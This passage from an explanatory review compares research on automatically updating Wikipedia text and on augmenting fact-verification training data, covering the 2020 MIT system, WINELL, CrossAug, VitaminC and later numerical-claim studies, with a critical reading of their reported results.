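In both tests, people or a search program had already matched each sentence to a text before the system received them. In MIT News, however, Shah looked forward to updates "with little to no human intervention", and the article raised the prospect of a system that would find new information on the web by itself. Such a system would have to notice that a sentence was out of date and decide whether the new information was true, two abilities that Shah and colleagues did not test.

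Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025) automated the search for new information with *WINELL*, a system that uses language models to work out what belongs in each section of a Wikipedia article, search the news for relevant developments and draft edits. People then review the drafts. The researchers trained a language model on past human edits to do the drafting.

To test the whole process, the researchers ran WINELL on 45 popular pages, using news from 2024, and compared its suggestions with more than 1,400 factual edits that people made to those pages that year. WINELL found 34.4% of the facts in the human edits, but only 15.4% when a fact also had to be in the right section. When they supplied the sources that the human editors had cited, the figures rose to 62.2% and 30.6%. Finding the right source and choosing where to put the information were therefore large parts of the difficulty, and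 Shah and colleagues' test set removes both problems.

WINELL's drafting step is closest to the MIT task, and it went better. In a separate test, the trained model included 91.7% of the key facts from a source, but also 18.7% of the commentary it should have left out. Five experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed 100 of WINELL's suggestions. They accepted 68% unchanged and 29% after revision, and rejected 3%. These figures cover only the edits WINELL proposed, and it missed many updates.

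Martin and Van Durme address contradictions more directly in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026). They borrow the idea of a pull request from software development, where a programmer proposes a change and others review it before it takes effect. Their program breaks the new sources into single factual claims and sorts them by whether the document already covers, lacks or contradicts them. It inserts relevant missing claims and flags the contradictions for a person to resolve.

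The MIT system changes existing text when a new claim contradicts it. Martin and Van Durme's program leaves the old text in place, because choosing between the two statements means deciding which source to believe, and they regard that as an open problem. In one experiment, they updated reports with later sources that sometimes disagreed with the earlier ones, such as by giving a margin of victory as 3% instead of 2.7%. The sources supported 81.1% of the claims in the resulting reports, compared with 66.6% for an adaptation of WINELL that rewrote each section directly from the source text.

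When the new source is right, this caution leaves the outdated statement in place until somebody reviews it. Martin and Van Durme had no human reviewers in their experiments, so they don't know whether the flags help editors make better or faster decisions.

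## Do rewritten sentences make better training data for fact-checkers, and what did VitaminC change?

Shah and colleagues used their system to generate deliberately false evidence supporting the claim in each of 41,850 refuted pairs from FEVER's training data, as in the Telemundo example. Each claim then appeared in the training set both as refuted and as supported.

If all the machine-written evidence carried the label "supports", a model could learn to predict the label from signs of machine writing and ignore the claim. Shah and colleagues therefore also added paraphrases of the real refuting evidence, labeled "refutes". They did the same when they tested the baselines.

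Crowd workers rated how well the new evidence agreed with the claims. The full system averaged 3.98 out of 5, close to the 4.15 for human-written evidence. Masked concatenation, the baseline with the same masker but only one encoder, averaged 2.05. It tended to leave the refuting sentence unchanged, so many of its "supports" labels were probably wrong.

### Where the 13% comes from

Shah and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER with and without the additions and tested it on 534 symmetric pairs. They also extended the test set by having crowd workers do the system's task by hand, editing the evidence in 500 refuted FEVER pairs to support the claim. The edited pairs and the 500 originals added 1,000 pairs to the test.

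| Evidence added to FEVER | Symmetric test (534 pairs) | Extended test (1,534 pairs) | Crowd-worker pairs alone (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.1% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| Full system | 67.8% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Masked concatenation | 63.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Claim extension | 65.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 64.6% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| Copy of the claim | 63.6% | 77.4% | 84.8% |

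The last column is calculated from the other two and does not appear in the paper. Rounding could shift its figures by about 0.1 points.

The 13% relative reduction in error reported in the paper's abstract comes from the extended test, where the error rate fell from 23.0% to 20.0%. On the symmetric test alone, it fell from 33.9% to 32.2%, a relative reduction of about 5%.

That smaller gain amounts to about nine of the 534 pairs, and Shah and colleagues don't report repeated runs. When Schuster and colleagues trained the same BERT baseline five times, its accuracy on the first version of the symmetric test had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the 2020 models varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of more than two points, so a gain of 1.7 points could easily be chance.

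Some evidence favours the system. Its output was the only addition that improved on plain FEVER in the symmetric test, and it was also ahead on a separate development set, by 63.8% to 62.7%. Using each claim as its own evidence also puts false claims under both labels, but it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Shah and colleagues attribute such failures to evidence that doesn't resemble Wikipedia text. This is plausible because a model can learn that a sentence supports an identical claim without learning anything about real evidence.

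The gain on the crowd-worker pairs is larger but harder to interpret. The 500 refuted pairs came from FEVER's training data, and the researchers don't say whether they held them out when training BERT. If they didn't hold them out, half of these test pairs were also training examples. The 41,850 rewrites may also have included supporting evidence for the same 500 claims, in which case BERT was trained on those claims with the label "supports".

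The baselines add to this concern. On the crowd-worker pairs, masked concatenation does about as well as the full system, although people judged that its evidence mostly failed to support the claims. Every other addition to the training data, including the copied claims, also beats training on FEVER alone. For these pairs, training on claims that appear under both labels may therefore matter more than the quality of the rewritten evidence.

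The two parts of the extended test probably also differ in design. The repository's current release has 712 test pairs in 178 groups of four. The paper's 534 pairs are exactly three-quarters of that, which suggests that Shah and colleagues left the original FEVER pair out of each group. Each original claim would then appear only with its label reversed, so a model that relied on the claim's wording would tend to get it wrong. The crowd-worker pairs include the originals, on which relying on the wording helps. This could explain some of the gap between 66.1% and 82.8% for the model trained on FEVER alone.

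### A simpler way to rewrite evidence

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, got a much larger improvement from a simpler method. They started with supported claims instead of refuted ones, and first used BART, a pretrained network that turns one text into another, to write a false version of each claim. In their example, the claim that the film *Little Miss Sunshine* was shot over 30 days was changed to say that it was shot in less than 10 days.

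The program then compares the two claims to find the words that changed. It replaces the old words in the evidence with the new ones, so the modified evidence supports the claim that filming took less than 10 days. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives four pairs, as in the symmetric test set. If more than three words changed, the program doesn't modify the evidence and keeps only the false claim paired with the original sentence, because longer swaps often produced nonsense.

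This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 58.8% to 68.9%, averaged over five runs. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 1.7 points, so the gain is far too large to be run-to-run variation. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell slightly, from 86.2% to 85.3%.

Lee and colleagues also tested the two kinds of new text separately. Symmetric accuracy rose to 61.0% when they added only the false claims and to 67.1% when they added only the altered evidence. Most of the benefit therefore came from pairing the same claim with two slightly different pieces of evidence, as the 2020 augmentation had done.

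The gains of 10.1 and 1.7 points are not directly comparable. BERT trained on FEVER alone scored 58.8% in one study and 66.1% in the other, so the tests or the training must have differed. Still, word swaps have a clear advantage over MIT's two-network system, which often masks and rewrites too much, because they leave every other word of the evidence in place. But swaps work only when the evidence repeats the claim's own words, and a sentence expressing the same fact may use different ones.

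Augmentation also competes with methods that need no new sentences. Lee and colleagues tested the better of the two methods in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, which reached 65.3% on the symmetric test, 3.6 points below CrossAug. More data helped little unless it separated the claim's wording from the label. When they nearly doubled FEVER's examples by paraphrasing its claims, symmetric accuracy rose by only 0.25 points.

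### Real edits in place of machine rewrites

A year after the AAAI paper, Schuster and Barzilay took a different approach with Adam Fisch, another MIT researcher. Their dataset, VitaminC, uses real updates like the one in the Halep example that Schuster and colleagues gave in 2019. When an editor updates a fact on Wikipedia, the page's history keeps the old and new sentences, which are nearly identical but lead to different verdicts on the same claim, so nobody has to invent the second sentence.

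Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay examined 304,671 Wikipedia edits and identified 107,056 that changed a fact. Annotators then wrote two opposing claims for an edit, one agreeing with the old sentence and one with the new.

Suppose an editor changes a film's reported earnings from $20 million to $30 million. One claim could be that the film earned less than $25 million, and the other that it earned more. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the reverse. The four claim-evidence pairs have the same structure as those in the symmetric test set, but both evidence sentences appeared on Wikipedia.

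The full VitaminC dataset has 488,904 claim-evidence pairs. About a third of them, 163,180, are synthetic: annotators changed the evidence by hand instead of taking it from a real edit. For these pairs, people did the work that the 2020 system had automated, on a scale that Schuster and colleagues had ruled out as too costly in 2019.

The synthetic pairs broaden the range of facts. Real edits tend to involve facts that change often, such as figures, and by one later count about 47% of VitaminC's real edits alter a number. A person's birthplace rarely changes, so a dataset made only of real edits would contain few examples of such facts.

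Training on VitaminC made fact-checking models more responsive to evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested how often a model changed its verdict on a claim when they replaced the evidence with the contrasting sentence, which required a different verdict. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases, and one trained on VitaminC did so in 86%.

On the symmetric test, VitaminC raised the accuracy of ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT, from 81.2% to 91.6%. This cut the error rate by more than half, while the 2020 augmentation cut it by about 5%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing machine-written evidence with human-written evidence, because VitaminC has far more pairs than the 41,850 that the MIT system produced, and ALBERT started from a much higher score than BERT. Some of the gain may also come from the similarity between VitaminC's synthetic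 pairs and the symmetric test, since people made both by altering evidence to reverse a verdict.

### What survived from the 2020 system

VitaminC kept the masking objective as a way to highlight the words that decide a verdict. Real edits made this easier to evaluate, since the words an editor changed are usually the ones that decide the verdict. They also made it easier to train, because the only target masks in 2020 came from a parser. With real edits as additional supervision, the F1 score for predicting which words an editor had changed rose from 31.2 to 59.1.

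Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay also kept the updating task, but replaced the two-encoder generator with the pretrained models BART and T5. They could train these directly on the task because VitaminC contains triples of outdated sentence, claim and correction, which FEVER lacks. BART's revisions succeeded in 76% of cases.

Schuster told BigDATAwire (2021) that the aim was to teach a model to "read the current sentence from Wikipedia" and find its answer there, instead of teaching it facts such as a city's population. A memorized figure will be wrong after the next census, but a model that reads the page can give the new one as soon as an editor enters it.

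VitaminC also introduced the task of telling factual edits apart from changes in style or wording, which was not in the 2020 paper. BigDATAwire reported that the model detected around 85% of factual changes. Such a model could alert editors of related articles that a fact has changed. But it works on edits that somebody has already made, so it doesn't find outdated sentences that nobody has noticed.

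The link between the 2020 augmentation and VitaminC's synthetic pairs is less certain. Both give a claim altered evidence that reverses its label, but so did the 2019 symmetric test set, and people wrote both that set and VitaminC's synthetic pairs by hand. The pairs could therefore be based on the test set rather than on the machine-written data from 2020. CrossAug is a clearer case of resemblance without documented influence. Lee and colleagues cite the 2019 paper on FEVER's bias and compare their method with its reweighting, but they don't cite the 2020 paper.

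### Numbers in claims and numbers in evidence

Researchers still use VitaminC to test newer language models. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, studied claims whose truth depends on a number. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on claims with altered numbers, such as an unemployment rate of "six percent" where the evidence gives 3.5%. The trained model reached 97.5% accuracy on a test set of original and altered claims.

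In all of those examples the claim changed and the evidence stayed the same. To test the reverse, Aarnes and Setty took the real numerical edits from VitaminC's test set, which gave them 5,227 contrastive pairs. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged the claim correctly against both versions of the evidence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | VitaminC, both versions correct | Altered-claims test, accuracy |
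| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | 84.3% | not reported |
| Altered claims | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC's numerical edits | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at detecting altered evidence. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close. For example, it classified "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. This check works when the false number is far from the true one, but it fails when the claim sets a threshold and the number in the evidence is just below it.

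Training on VitaminC's edits fixed this problem, though the comparison with the untrained model slightly exaggerates the benefit. The untrained model gave no usable verdict on 5.9% of the individual claim-evidence pairs, and Aarnes and Setty counted those as errors. Of the verdicts it gave, 96.7% were correct, compared with 98.1% for the model trained on VitaminC.

The model trained on VitaminC alone did poorly on altered claims, so neither kind of example could replace the other. Similarly, CrossAug did better on the symmetric test with altered claims and altered evidence together than with either alone.
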